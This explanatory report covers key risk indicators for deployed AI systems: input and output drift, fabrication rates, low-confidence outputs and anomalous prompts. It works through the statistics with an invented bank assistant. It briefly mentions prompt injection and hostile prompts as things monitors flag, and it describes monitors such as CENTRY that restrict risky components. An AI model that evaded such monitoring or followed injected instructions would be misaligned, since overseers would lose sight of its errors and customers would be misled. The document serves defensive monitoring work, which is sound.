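# Key risk indicators for deployed AI systems: drift, fabrication rates, low-confidence outputs and anomalous prompts

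## What a key risk indicator is, and what the four indicators measure

A key risk indicator is a measurement that an organisation takes regularly because it expects a change in the number to indicate a rise in risk. A bank might count customer complaints every month because it believes a rising count points to mistakes in payment processing. Organisations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems can track four such measurements: how far a system's inputs and outputs have moved from an earlier reference period (drift), how often the system presents falsehoods as fact (the fabrication rate), how many of its outputs have a low confidence score, and how many unusual or hostile prompts people send to it. None of these measurements counts financial losses or injuries, so their value as risk indicators depends on whether they change before such harm occurs, which has to be established with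 evidence.

### Origins in bank supervision

Key risk indicators come from operational risk management in banks. The Basel Committee, where national bank supervisors agree on common standards, defines operational risk in its current guidance, *Operational risk* (2026), as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". This includes employee fraud and computer failures, but not borrowers' failure to repay, which is credit risk.

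Operational risk gained prominence through several events of the 1990s, including the collapse of Barings Bank, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*. A working group of the Basel Committee then interviewed about thirty major banks, and the Basel Committee (1998) reported that most were only in the early stages of building a framework to measure and monitor such risk. For the Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014), 60 systemically important banks in 20 jurisdictions rated their own practices, and they gave key risk and performance indicators the lowest ratings of all the operational risk tools. More than half of the banks had still not fully introduced these indicators across all business lines. Supervisors did not check the banks' answers on site, so the true position may have been worse.

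The Committee now uses the term "metrics", which may be simple event counts or the output of more elaborate models. It says that effective metrics link clearly to particular risks and controls, and that banks track them over time against agreed thresholds. The Committee also states that metrics provide early warning, but it gives no evidence for this in the passage, and the professional guidance on indicators is much more cautious.

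### Performance measures, and leading and lagging indicators

A key performance indicator measures how well a process is doing against its targets. The Basel Committee's *Sound Practices for the Management and Supervision of Operational Risk*, a consultation draft of the principles that supervisors adopted in 2011, makes the usual distinction: risk indicators track the main drivers of exposure to a risk, while performance indicators give insight into the state of operational processes. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, instead says that performance indicators measure the past, while risk indicators must anticipate the future.

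Whether a measure is a risk, performance or control indicator depends on who uses it. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), guidance from a professional body of risk managers, illustrates this with the number of trades that a bank has made but not yet confirmed with the other party. For the staff who confirm trades, the number measures how well their control works. For the dealers, it is at best a performance measure, since it reflects their errors. For the staff who settle trades, it is a risk indicator, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail at settlement. Similarly, engineers may use an AI system's fabrication rate as a measure of quality, while the legal department may use it as a warning of legal claims.

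A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, while a lagging indicator records harm already done. The CFA Institute illustrates a leading indicator with a portfolio split equally between three shares. When the manager sells one and divides the money between the other two, the portfolio's calculated annual volatility rises from about 38% to about 46%, and the investor can see this increase before losing anything.

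The Institute of Operational Risk considers truly leading indicators rare and finds them mostly among measures of underlying causes, such as the state of staff, processes and technology. Extending a trend line into the future does not produce a leading indicator, because it assumes that everything else stays the same. Even a prompt measurement describes the past by the time someone has collected, checked and distributed the data.

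Many indicators are also both leading and lagging. Unresolved complaints record mistakes that have already happened, but they may precede a lawsuit. Calling an indicator "leading" therefore makes little sense without naming the harm it is supposed to precede.

### What makes a good indicator

The Institute of Operational Risk sets out six desirable characteristics.

- **Relevance.** The indicator has an explicit relationship to a specific risk. The relationship can lapse as risks change, so managers need to review it.
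- **Measurability.** The indicator is a count, amount, percentage, ratio or duration that staff can measure repeatedly with reasonable precision. Everyone concerned agrees beforehand on how to calculate it and what to leave out.
- **Predictive value.** The indicator gives a leading, current or lagging view of exposure. Most managers want the leading view, though the Institute sees uses for all three.
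- **Ease of monitoring.** The data are cheap to collect and simple to interpret. The Institute advises organisations to begin with a few indicators that staff compile by hand, and to automate only those that prove useful.
- **Auditability.** Someone independent, normally the internal audit function, can verify how the organisation chose the indicator and where the data come from.
- **Comparability.** A benchmark exists. Staff turnover of 3% to 5% a year means little until a manager knows what is normal for similar departments or firms.

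The third characteristic is weaker than its name suggests, since a purely lagging count can satisfy it. An indicator could have all six characteristics without ever having changed before a loss occurred.

Organisations usually attach thresholds to their indicators. In one example from the Institute of Operational Risk, staff turnover above 20% is reported to the operational risk committee and turnover above 25% to the board. Such thresholds are open to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Managers held accountable for an indicator may start working to improve its value and neglect the underlying risk. When it released the guidance, the Institute also cautioned against a "traffic light mentality" that replaces judgement with coloured thresholds.

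### Deployed AI systems

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the United States standards agency NIST, defines the post-deployment period as starting once a system is at least partly in operation. A deployed AI system is thus one that real users or processes already rely on. Many such systems now contain a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, usually by predicting one fragment at a time.

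AI systems still need monitoring after they have been tested for release. Rao and colleagues note that developers mostly run those tests in controlled environments, and that the same input can produce different outputs at different times. Their report, based on a literature review and three workshops, describes a field without settled measures. One workshop participant said "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Banks have begun monitoring anyway. *Model drift, data leaks and deepfakes*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that track whether a predictive model's error rate is rising and log the questions put to generative systems to find attempted prompt injections (text written to override a system's instructions).

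A label is the verified correct answer or verdict for one case. A reviewer can score the system's output against it. Labels usually cost money because a person has to establish the truth, and some arrive only months later. A baseline is the period or data set that represents acceptable operation. Later measurements are meaningful only when compared with it.

To illustrate the definitions, suppose a bank runs a language-model assistant that answers 100,000 customer questions a week about accounts, cards and fees. The bank's baseline is the assistant's first month, when staff found its answers satisfactory. Each week staff check 1,000 answers against the bank's documents. All figures for this bank are made up.

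### The four indicators

| Indicator | Unit | Numerator | Denominator | Supposed route to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | One monitored feature (a recorded property of inputs or outputs, such as topic or length) in one period | Features that differ from the baseline by more than a set amount | All monitored features | The system meets cases unlike those it handled well, and its errors increase |
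| Fabrication rate | One claim, answer or conversation | Units that contain a fabrication | All units that a reviewer has checked | People act on false statements |
| Low-confidence output | One output | Outputs with a confidence score below the cut-off | All outputs with a score | Low scores go with wrong outputs, which then reach users |
| Anomalous prompts | One prompt | Prompts that a filter flags | All prompts in the period | Attackers defeat the system's limits, or people use it for tasks that nobody tested |

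Drift is a change from the baseline in a system's inputs, in its outputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. It is the hardest of the four indicators to express as a fraction, and many teams instead report a single figure for the distance between two distributions. The three kinds of change have different consequences. If mortgage questions rise from 5% to 15% of the bank's traffic, the inputs have drifted, but this doesn't harm customers as long as the assistant answers mortgage questions well. If the bank raises its overdraft fee and nobody updates the document the assistant relies on, customers will ask the same questions as before and get the same answers, which are now wrong. Comparing inputs and outputs with the baseline would show no change, so the bank would need fresh labels to detect the error. Harmful shift is drift that raises the system's error or loss by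 more than a stated tolerance, so the rise in mortgage questions would not qualify.

A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. A fabrication rate cannot be interpreted without its unit. Suppose the 1,000 answers that the bank's staff check contain 5,000 factual claims, and the staff find 20 fabricated claims spread over 15 answers. The rate is then 0.4% of claims or 1.5% of answers, and a manager could truthfully report either. Both figures cover only the checked answers, so the rate for the other 99,000 has to be inferred. Some organisations check more answers with a judge model, a language model that scores another model's outputs, but the judge's mistakes then affect the rate.

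The low-confidence indicator measures the share of outputs whose confidence score falls below a set cut-off. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, a figure the model gives when asked, or the agreement between several answers to the same question. If 4,000 of the bank's 100,000 answers score below a cut-off of 0.6, the share is 4%. Measuring it takes little effort because it needs no labels. Its link to harm depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The indicator misses confident errors, such as a fabricated fee with a score of 0.95. Goodhart's law applies here too, because a team under pressure to reduce the share can simply lower the cut-off.

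An anomalous prompt is an input that is rare or unlike the baseline traffic, or one that matches a known pattern of attack or misuse. A harmless prompt may count as anomalous just because the customer wrote it in Welsh, while an attack written in ordinary banking language may meet neither criterion. The share of prompts that are anomalous is a safer measure than the raw count, which rises with traffic, but it can still mislead when one person sends the same odd prompt two hundred times.

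Indicators measured earlier in the chain of events can give more warning. Incoming questions can change before the system gives any wrong answers. By the time staff find a fabrication in last week's sample, it has usually reached a customer, so the fabrication rate can give warning only of later events, such as a complaint or a financial loss. Confidence scores fall in between. The bank could hold back a low-scoring answer before the customer sees it, but a weekly total arrives too late for that.

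### When an indicator predicts harm

An indicator raises an alarm when it crosses its threshold. It predicts harm if its alarms come before the harm, catch most harmful episodes and are not mostly false. Operational risk managers accept, at least in principle, that checking this is necessary. The Institute of Operational Risk included a section on validating indicators after the event in a later update of its guidance.

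Suppose the invented bank looks back over 104 weeks. It counts any run of wrong answers that costs customers money as a harmful episode, and checks whether its drift alarm sounded in the week before each episode began.

| | Harmful episode began the next week | No harmful episode began the next week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| No alarm | 1 | 90 | 91 |
| Total | 4 | 100 | 104 |

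The alarm caught three of the four episodes, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless periods or cases in which the indicator raises an alarm, which in this example is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are followed by, or correspond to, a real problem, which is 3 out of 13, or 23%. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the harm. If the alarm sounded on a Monday and the episode began on the Wednesday of the next week, the bank had nine days to act. This indicator gives enough warning and catches most episodes, but it fails the test because more than three quarters of its alarms are false.

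A false alarm rate of 10% means that the indicator raised an alarm in 10% of the weeks that did not precede an episode. It is easily mistaken for the share of alarms that are false, which can be much higher when harm is rare. If 20 of the 104 weeks had preceded an episode, the same indicator, with the same 75% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate, would have raised 15 correct alarms and about 8 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 64%. An indicator that performs well in a test with many harmful cases may therefore do much worse in a service where harm is unusual.

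The same arithmetic applies to single cases. If 50 of the week's 100,000 prompts are attacks, and a filter flags 45 of them along with 1% of the harmless prompts, staff receive about 1,045 flagged prompts, of which about 4% are attacks. Whether that is tolerable depends on what each alarm leads to. Reading the flagged prompts at a minute each takes one person about 17 hours, which a bank might accept, but it would be unlikely to accept the same proportion of false alarms if each one shut the assistant down.

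If the bank's staff respond to an alarm and correct a faulty document before any customer loses money, a count based only on harm would record the alarm as false. The definition of positive predictive value therefore counts an alarm as correct if it corresponds to a real problem or if harm follows. To apply this definition, someone has to investigate each alarm and record what they found.

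## What statistical theory says about drift alarms

A drift alarm goes off when recent data differ from the baseline by more than a set amount. Statistical theory can establish how often the alarm will go off when nothing has changed, how large a change it is likely to detect, and which changes it cannot detect. Much of the theory comes from credit scoring, where banks have long had to decide whether a model fitted to earlier applicants still suits the current ones.

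### Changes in inputs, in outcomes and in the relation between them

Let X stand for an input and Y for its correct answer. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the probability of each answer given the input. In covariate shift, the inputs P(X) change but P(Y | X) stays the same, as with the rise in mortgage questions at the invented bank. In label shift, the mix of outcomes P(Y) changes but each outcome still comes with the same kinds of input. For example, a diagnostic system may see more patients with flu during flu season, with the same symptoms as before. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer.

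Real changes often don't fit neatly into covariate shift or label shift. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) give the example of an epidemic, which can raise the number of cases while mutations alter the symptoms, so neither category applies.

Concept drift is the hardest change to monitor because unlabeled data cannot reveal it. In the example of the outdated overdraft fee, every statistic that the bank computes from questions, answers or confidence scores has the same value as it would have without the fee change. An alarm based on these statistics, however sensitive, must therefore go off in both cases or in neither. If it goes off in 5% of harmless weeks, it also goes off in 5% of weeks with this fault, so it is useless for finding the fault.

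Monitoring teams can get round this only by using labels or a substitute such as complaints, or by assuming a link between inputs and errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that label-free methods with guaranteed false alarm rates need assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to validate. Credit scoring has the same problem. According to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, the inputs to a debt collection model may look stable while inflation or higher interest rates reduce people's ability to pay.

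The opposite problem is that many input changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct a case in which one of two classes falls from 70% to 30% of the data. The classes lie far apart, so a model that separates them well at baseline continues to do so. When the classes are closer together and many data points are ambiguous, the same kind of change can raise or lower the error rate, depending on which class was common at baseline. An alarm on the class shares would go off whether the change was harmful, harmless or beneficial.

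### The population stability index

The most common drift statistic in banking is the population stability index. An analyst divides the data into categories, or cuts a numerical feature into ranges called bins, and records the share of cases in each. If bᵢ is the baseline share of bin i and cᵢ its current share, then

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / bᵢ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so every change adds to the total, and the index is zero only if all shares are the same.

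Suppose 50% of the bank's questions are about accounts, 30% about cards and 20% about fees, and the shares then change to 40%, 30% and 30%. The accounts term is −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50), or about 0.022. The cards term is zero, and the fees term is 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.041. The index is the sum of these terms, about 0.063.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual cut-offs to a 1994 book by Lewis. In his example, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. Sources including *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, and *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, from the statistical software company Minitab, set the upper limit at 0.2. The bank would take no action under any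 of these rules, although the share of fee questions has risen by half.

Whether that decision is right depends on facts the formula does not include. If the assistant gets 1% of account questions wrong, 2% of card questions and 5% of fee questions, its overall error rate rises from 2.1% to 2.5%. If the error rates for account and fee questions are swapped, the overall rate falls by the same 0.4 points. The index is 0.063 in both cases.

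If the error rate within each category stays constant, the size of the change in the categories' shares limits how much the overall error rate can change. Potgieter and colleagues show that if no category's share of a loan portfolio moves by more than δ, the average default probability changes by at most δ times the sum of the categories' default probabilities. For the bank's assistant, the same reasoning gives a maximum change of 0.10 × (1% + 2% + 5%), or 0.8 percentage points. A bank that knows its error rate by topic can therefore calculate when an input change is too small to matter. The limit doesn't hold under concept drift, which changes the error rates within categories.

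### How large the index is when nothing has changed

Two samples from the same population never have exactly the same shares, so the index is above zero even without drift. Its expected value follows in three steps. When the shares are close, ln(cᵢ / bᵢ) is approximately (cᵢ − bᵢ) / bᵢ, so each term of the index is roughly (cᵢ − bᵢ)² / bᵢ. If the true share of the bin is πᵢ in both periods, and the samples contain n and m cases, the expected squared difference is πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by πᵢ and adding up over B bins, where the values of 1 − πᵢ sum to B − 1, gives

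expected PSI without drift ≈ (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins and 100 cases on each side, this is 9 × 0.02, or 0.18. A team using the customary alarm threshold of 0.2 would be close to it in an average week when nothing had changed.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the full distribution. Without drift, the index divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, a standard distribution for sums of squared random errors. From this one can calculate that the index would exceed 0.2 in about 35% of comparisons in the example. The threshold for a false alarm rate of 5% depends heavily on the number of cases:

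| Cases in each sample (ten bins) | Average index without drift | Threshold for a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 400 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |

These figures are approximations that improve with sample size. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in the smaller sample and an expected count of at least five, preferably ten, in every bin. In their simulations with 200 cases in each sample, a test that should have raised false alarms 5% of the time raised them up to 6.1% of the time and detected a real shift only 32% of the time.

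Potgieter and colleagues simulated the usual cut-offs, treating the baseline as exactly known. With 50 current cases, ten bins and no drift, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of a million simulated samples. With 500 cases and a real shift whose true index was 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of them. They count the second result as a failure to detect drift, but it could also show that a large sample measures an index of 0.1 accurately, and 0.1 is below the cut-off. Whether the cut-off missed anything depends on whether a shift of that size does harm.

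Treating a sampled baseline as exact also raises the false alarm rate. Ba calculates that with five categories and two samples of equal size, an intended rate of 5% becomes about 31.5%. Minitab states that the index tends to increase with sample size, so larger thresholds may be appropriate for larger samples. But the formula implies that, without drift, the average index falls as the samples grow.

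The index also fails when a category appears in only one of the two samples, because the logarithm is then infinite or undefined. To avoid this, analysts merge small categories or use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite because it compares each sample with the average of the two.

### Comparing ordered values and text

For values with a natural order, such as prompt length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every value x, the analyst finds the share of cases at or below x in each sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of baseline prompts but only 45% of current prompts have at most 20 words, the gap at x = 20 is 0.15. The test does not suit categories without an order, such as topics, because the result would depend on the order in which the analyst listed them.

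The test's weakness as an alarm is its sensitivity in large samples. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, men make up 50% of customers at baseline and 50.5% of a later sample of 100,000. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so if there were no drift, a gap at least this large would occur in 0.15% of samples. A bank that tests at the 5% level would raise an alarm over this half-point change. The alarm would be statistically correct, since the share probably has changed, but a risk manager, who cares about harm, would count it as false. Statistical false alarm rates cover only periods without drift, so they leave out alarms about harmless drift, and a large service may drift slightly nearly all the time.

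Text has no natural order and too many possible values to count, so monitoring teams usually turn each prompt or answer into an embedding. An embedding is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a trained model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Teams can then group the embeddings into clusters and apply the stability index to the share of texts in each cluster, or compare the two sets of embeddings directly.

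Maximum mean discrepancy is a common way to compare baseline and current embeddings directly. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, that equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity between pairs within the baseline, plus the average similarity between pairs within the current sample, minus twice the average similarity between pairs with one member from each. If the three averages are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, the result is 0.60 + 0.50 − 0.90 = 0.20. If both samples come from the same population, the averages should be nearly the same and the result close to zero. To judge whether 0.20 is unusual, the analyst pools the two samples, divides them at random many times, and counts how often a random division gives a discrepancy at least as large.

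With a suitable kernel, this method can in principle detect any difference between two distributions of embeddings, given enough data. It cannot detect differences that the embedding model leaves out. For example, two questions that differ by one "not" may have nearly the same embedding but opposite answers. A harmless change from formal to casual English may also shift every embedding. The result is hard to interpret too, because a value of 0.20 doesn't correspond to any particular number of changed prompts or wrong answers.

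### Repeated testing and control limits

When there is no drift, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons on average. Monitoring systems run many tests. A team that tests 20 features every day for 30 days runs 600 tests, and should expect 600 × 0.05 = 30 false alarms if nothing changes. Correlation between the features makes the alarms cluster but does not change this average. If the features are independent, at least one false alarm occurs on 64% of days.

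The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the month below 5%, each of the 600 tests must use a threshold of about 0.008%, which makes modest real changes hard to detect. Ba recommends the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 20 features, the team sorts the day's p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on in equal steps up to 5%. It finds the last p-value below its limit, then raises an alarm for that feature and all those before it. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the alarms will be for features that have not drifted.

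Repeatedly checking the same growing sample causes a separate problem, because each check is another chance for an error. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a stream of data with a known average and calculated a standard lower bound on that average, which should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong that often for any one sample size chosen in advance. When they recalculated it as new data came in, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

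Control limits, which come from industrial quality control, are a simpler way to handle repeated measurements. The team calculates an indicator's average and standard deviation over a stable period and raises an alarm when a new value lies more than three standard deviations from the average. If the values are independent and follow a normal distribution, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 measurements. For 20 features measured daily, that is between one and two false alarms a month instead of 30. A small lasting change may stay within these limits for a long time, so some charts add up successive deviations instead of judging each value alone.

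The standard deviation has to be calculated from the observed differences between periods. If mortgage questions are 5% of the bank's 100,000 weekly questions, limits based on sampling theory alone would be about 4.8% and 5.2%. An ordinary change in interest rates or an advertising campaign would push the share outside them. Limits based on how much the share varied over 20 satisfactory weeks would allow for such events.

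### A test for harmful shift

These methods all measure how much the data have changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the system's errors have increased by more than a set tolerance, which is the definition of harmful shift. Their test needs labels.

1. The team chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each case. For the bank, an answer with a fabrication could count as 1 and any other answer as 0. The average loss over all cases is the risk.
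2. It sets a tolerance, such as two percentage points, and the largest acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm, such as 5%. It usually divides this probability equally between the two bounds that follow.
3. It labels a random sample from the baseline and calculates an upper bound on the baseline risk. With 97.5% confidence, the true risk is no higher than this bound.
4. As labels for current cases arrive, it updates a lower bound on the current risk. This bound is wide enough to hold at every update simultaneously with 97.5% probability, which removes the problem of repeated checking.
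5. It raises an alarm as soon as the lower bound on current risk exceeds the upper bound on baseline risk plus the tolerance.

If the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance, the alarm condition can be met only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. Each is wrong with a probability of at most 2.5%, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. An alarm counts as false if there has been no harmful shift, even if the data have drifted without changing the error rate. The result requires the labelled cases to be a random sample. If staff label only the answers that customers complain about, it applies only to those answers.

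The cost lies in the number of labels. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a general result on averages of bounded values, the margin that the team must add to the observed baseline risk is

margin = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of labels and δ the chance that the bound is wrong. For 1,000 labels and 97.5% confidence, δ is 0.025 and the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. Suppose the bank finds fabrications in 1.5% of 1,000 baseline answers. The upper bound is 5.8%, and with a tolerance of two points the alarm line is 7.8%. Even before allowing for the margin on the current sample, the fabrication rate would have to be five times the observed baseline rate to trigger an alarm. Reducing the baseline margin to one point would take about 18,400 labels, or some 1,500 hours of work at five minutes each.

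Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic when errors are rare, because it ignores how little the losses vary. Using bounds that account for the variation, Podkopaev and Ramdas got a margin of about 2.5 points from 1,000 labels in a simulation. Zhang and colleagues save labels another way, by combining a few verified ones with many that a model generates.

A less obvious weakness is that the test can be slow to detect late changes. When the data may drift gradually, the test tracks the running risk, which is the average since monitoring began. Suppose the error rate is 2% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 12%, and the tolerance is five points. The running average takes another 50 weeks to reach 7%, so the alarm would be at least that late even if the bank knew every error rate exactly. The remedy is to start a new test at every time step and act on the first one that raises an alarm. With a 5% level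 and weekly steps, the guarantee is then only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 weeks.

The test also gives somewhat less advance warning, because it depends on errors that have already occurred and that someone has checked. Labels can take a long time to arrive. For credit models, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a typical outcome period of 12 months, and banks test the stability of inputs because they cannot wait that long to learn whether a model is accurate.

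### The choice of baseline

A fixed baseline, such as the assistant's first month, can reveal slow change, but over time it may keep raising alarms about changes the bank has already examined and accepted. A rolling baseline, such as the previous week, adapts to these changes but can miss a slow trend. If mortgage questions rise by one point a week from 5% to 31% of traffic over half a year, the stability index for mortgage versus other questions never exceeds 0.002 from one week to the next, but it reaches about 0.56 when measured against the first week.

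Tests that compare each new case with all earlier ones in the stream have a similar weakness. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that the evidence for a shift can fade as the shifted data become the "new normal". If the rolling periods overlap, they also share cases, so the formulas for the index's noise, which require independent samples, no longer apply.

Seasonal traffic should be compared with traffic from similar periods. The bank may get more questions about tax certificates every spring, so a December baseline would trigger an alarm each year. Last spring is a better baseline, but products and customers have changed since then. One possible compromise is to compare weekly traffic with the same season in the previous year but track the error rate against a fixed standard, because wrong answers are just as bad for customers when they follow a seasonal pattern.

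A faulty baseline affects relative tests most. If 10% of answers were already wrong in the first month, a test with a two-point tolerance should not raise an alarm when 12% are wrong. A baseline can also be free of errors but unrepresentative, for example if the first users were mostly young customers with simple questions. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for an absolute limit instead of a comparison, such as an alarm when accuracy falls below 80%. This protects against a poor starting point, as long as someone can say what level is acceptable.

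A model update invalidates only part of the baseline. Incoming questions remain comparable at first, but the new model may write longer answers or give generally higher confidence scores. Output statistics will then show drift on the day of the update, whether the answers have become better or worse. The bank could separate the effect of the update from any change in traffic by running the old and new models on the same stored questions and having staff label both sets of answers. Output alarms mean little until the bank has a new baseline for the outputs. Replacing the embedding model or the judge model also makes the figures no longer comparable with earlier ones, even though customers see no difference.

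### Finding the component at fault

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause of the drift. The terms of the stability index show which category contributed most. In the bank's example, fee questions account for about two thirds of the 0.063, but the index doesn't show why customers ask more about fees. Du Pisanie and colleagues add that a stability measure cannot distinguish a new population from a new way of recording the same one. For example, if a new lender checks the credit record of everyone in the market, each person gains an extra credit enquiry. A model that treats enquiries as a sign of risk would then rate everyone as riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed.

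The monitor proposed in *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) is designed to estimate the source of the risk as well as its size. It has access only to the AI system's inputs and actions. From these it maintains probability estimates for four hidden quantities, or latent states. One represents the fast-changing interaction with users, and three slower ones represent the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. The monitor predicts the next interaction, measures how improbable the actual one was, and revises its estimates to account for the difference. It can then restrict the component it rates riskiest, for example by switching to another model.

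This gives an investigator a ranked list of possible causes, which an ordinary drift alarm does not. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone does not determine how the risk is split between the components. A total risk of 5 could be 3 from the data and 1 each from the hardware and model, or 3 from the model and 1 each from the data and hardware, and both splits might produce the same behaviour. The ranking then depends on the initial assumptions. They propose linking the hidden states to real causes through a database of cases in which experiments, audits or incident investigations have established the cause. Their mathematical guarantees depend on stated assumptions, including that the risk estimates are calibrated, and an organisation would need many such cases to check the calibration.

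The bank can get similar evidence by experiment. It could run last week's questions through the assistant twice more, once with the previous model and the current documents and once with the current model and the previous documents, and have staff label the answers. If the errors disappear only with the previous model, the model update is the likely cause. For the overdraft fee, both runs would give the same wrong answer, and staff would find the fault only by checking the documents against the bank's actual charges.

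## What statistical theory says about sampled fabrication rates

Checking every answer for fabrications would take too long, so organisations usually check a sample and infer the rate for the rest. The estimate depends on the unit they count, how they choose the sample, how accurately they identify fabrications, and how they calculate the rate from the results.

### Claims, answers and conversations

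Suppose staff at the invented bank read 100 complete conversations of four answers each. The answers contain 2,000 factual claims. The staff find 16 fabricated claims, spread across 12 answers in 9 conversations.

| Unit | Units with a fabrication | Units checked | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 16 | 2,000 | 0.8% |
| Answer | 12 | 400 | 3.0% |
| Conversation | 9 | 100 | 9.0% |

No fixed formula converts one of these rates into another. If each claim independently had a 0.8% chance of being false, 3.9% of five-claim answers (1 − 0.992⁵) and 14.8% of twenty-claim conversations would contain a fabrication. The bank's figures are lower because its fabrications cluster. One reason for clustering is that a wrong statement early in a conversation can lead to others later. *HalluHard* (2026), a fabrication test, therefore uses 950 multi-turn conversations.

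The claim rate and the share of answers containing a fabrication can move in opposite directions. Suppose an update doubles the length of answers to ten claims and lowers the claim rate to 0.6%. If claims are independent, the share of answers containing a fabrication would rise from 3.9% to 5.8%. The choice of unit also affects how large an improvement appears. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that one new model has a 26% lower rate of incorrect claims than its predecessor, but 44% fewer responses with a major factual error.

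### Choosing and judging the sample

A sample supports conclusions about the whole service only if the bank knows each answer's chance of selection and no answer has a chance of zero. Drawing 400 of the week's 100,000 answers at random meets this condition, since each has a 0.4% chance. Customer complaints don't meet it, because customers who believe a false answer have no reason to complain. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content its policies forbid. Across those policies, this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

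Reviewers also need a rule for claims they can neither confirm nor refute. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) splits 31,608 outputs into 85,022 claims, of which 5,540 were fabricated and 2,189 unverifiable. The fabrication rate is 6.5% if the unverifiable claims count as sound, 6.7% if they are excluded, and 9.1% if they count as fabrications. The bank's assistant should rely on the bank's documents, so a claim that appears in none of them is a fabrication even if it is true.

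Human verdicts contain errors too. Pinterest validates its machine labels against the majority vote of three people, and Dobi and colleagues report that the majority's verdicts differ measurably from a single reviewer's. The calculations below treat the staff's verdicts as correct, so they understate the uncertainty.

### The precision of a sampled rate

Suppose the bank now draws 400 separate answers at random and finds fabrications in 12, a rate of 3.0%. Another random 400 would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: the method produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of samples. For an observed share p among n answers, the Wilson interval is

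( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. For 12 in 400 it runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, so between 1,700 and 5,200 of the week's answers may contain a fabrication. The interval would be almost the same if the assistant answered a million questions a week, since precision depends mainly on the number of answers checked.

A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), relies on a normal approximation that works badly for small samples and rare events. If a sample contains no fabrications, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

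A sample of 400 answers with no fabrications is compatible with a true rate of 0.75%, or about 750 fabricated answers a week. This matters because a bank might well treat such a sample as good news. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no fabrications in 400 answers is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is 0.75%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3/n, where n is the sample size. The Wilson interval gives a somewhat higher limit of 0.95%, because it divides the permitted 5% error between its two ends. In smaller samples, a zero count is very weak evidence of a low rate. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective behaviour in chatbots, observed some behaviours in none of 30 responses, and the Wilson intervals for these still extend to 11.4%.

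By the same rule, the bank would have to check 30,000 answers without finding a fabrication to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of work.

### Detecting a rise

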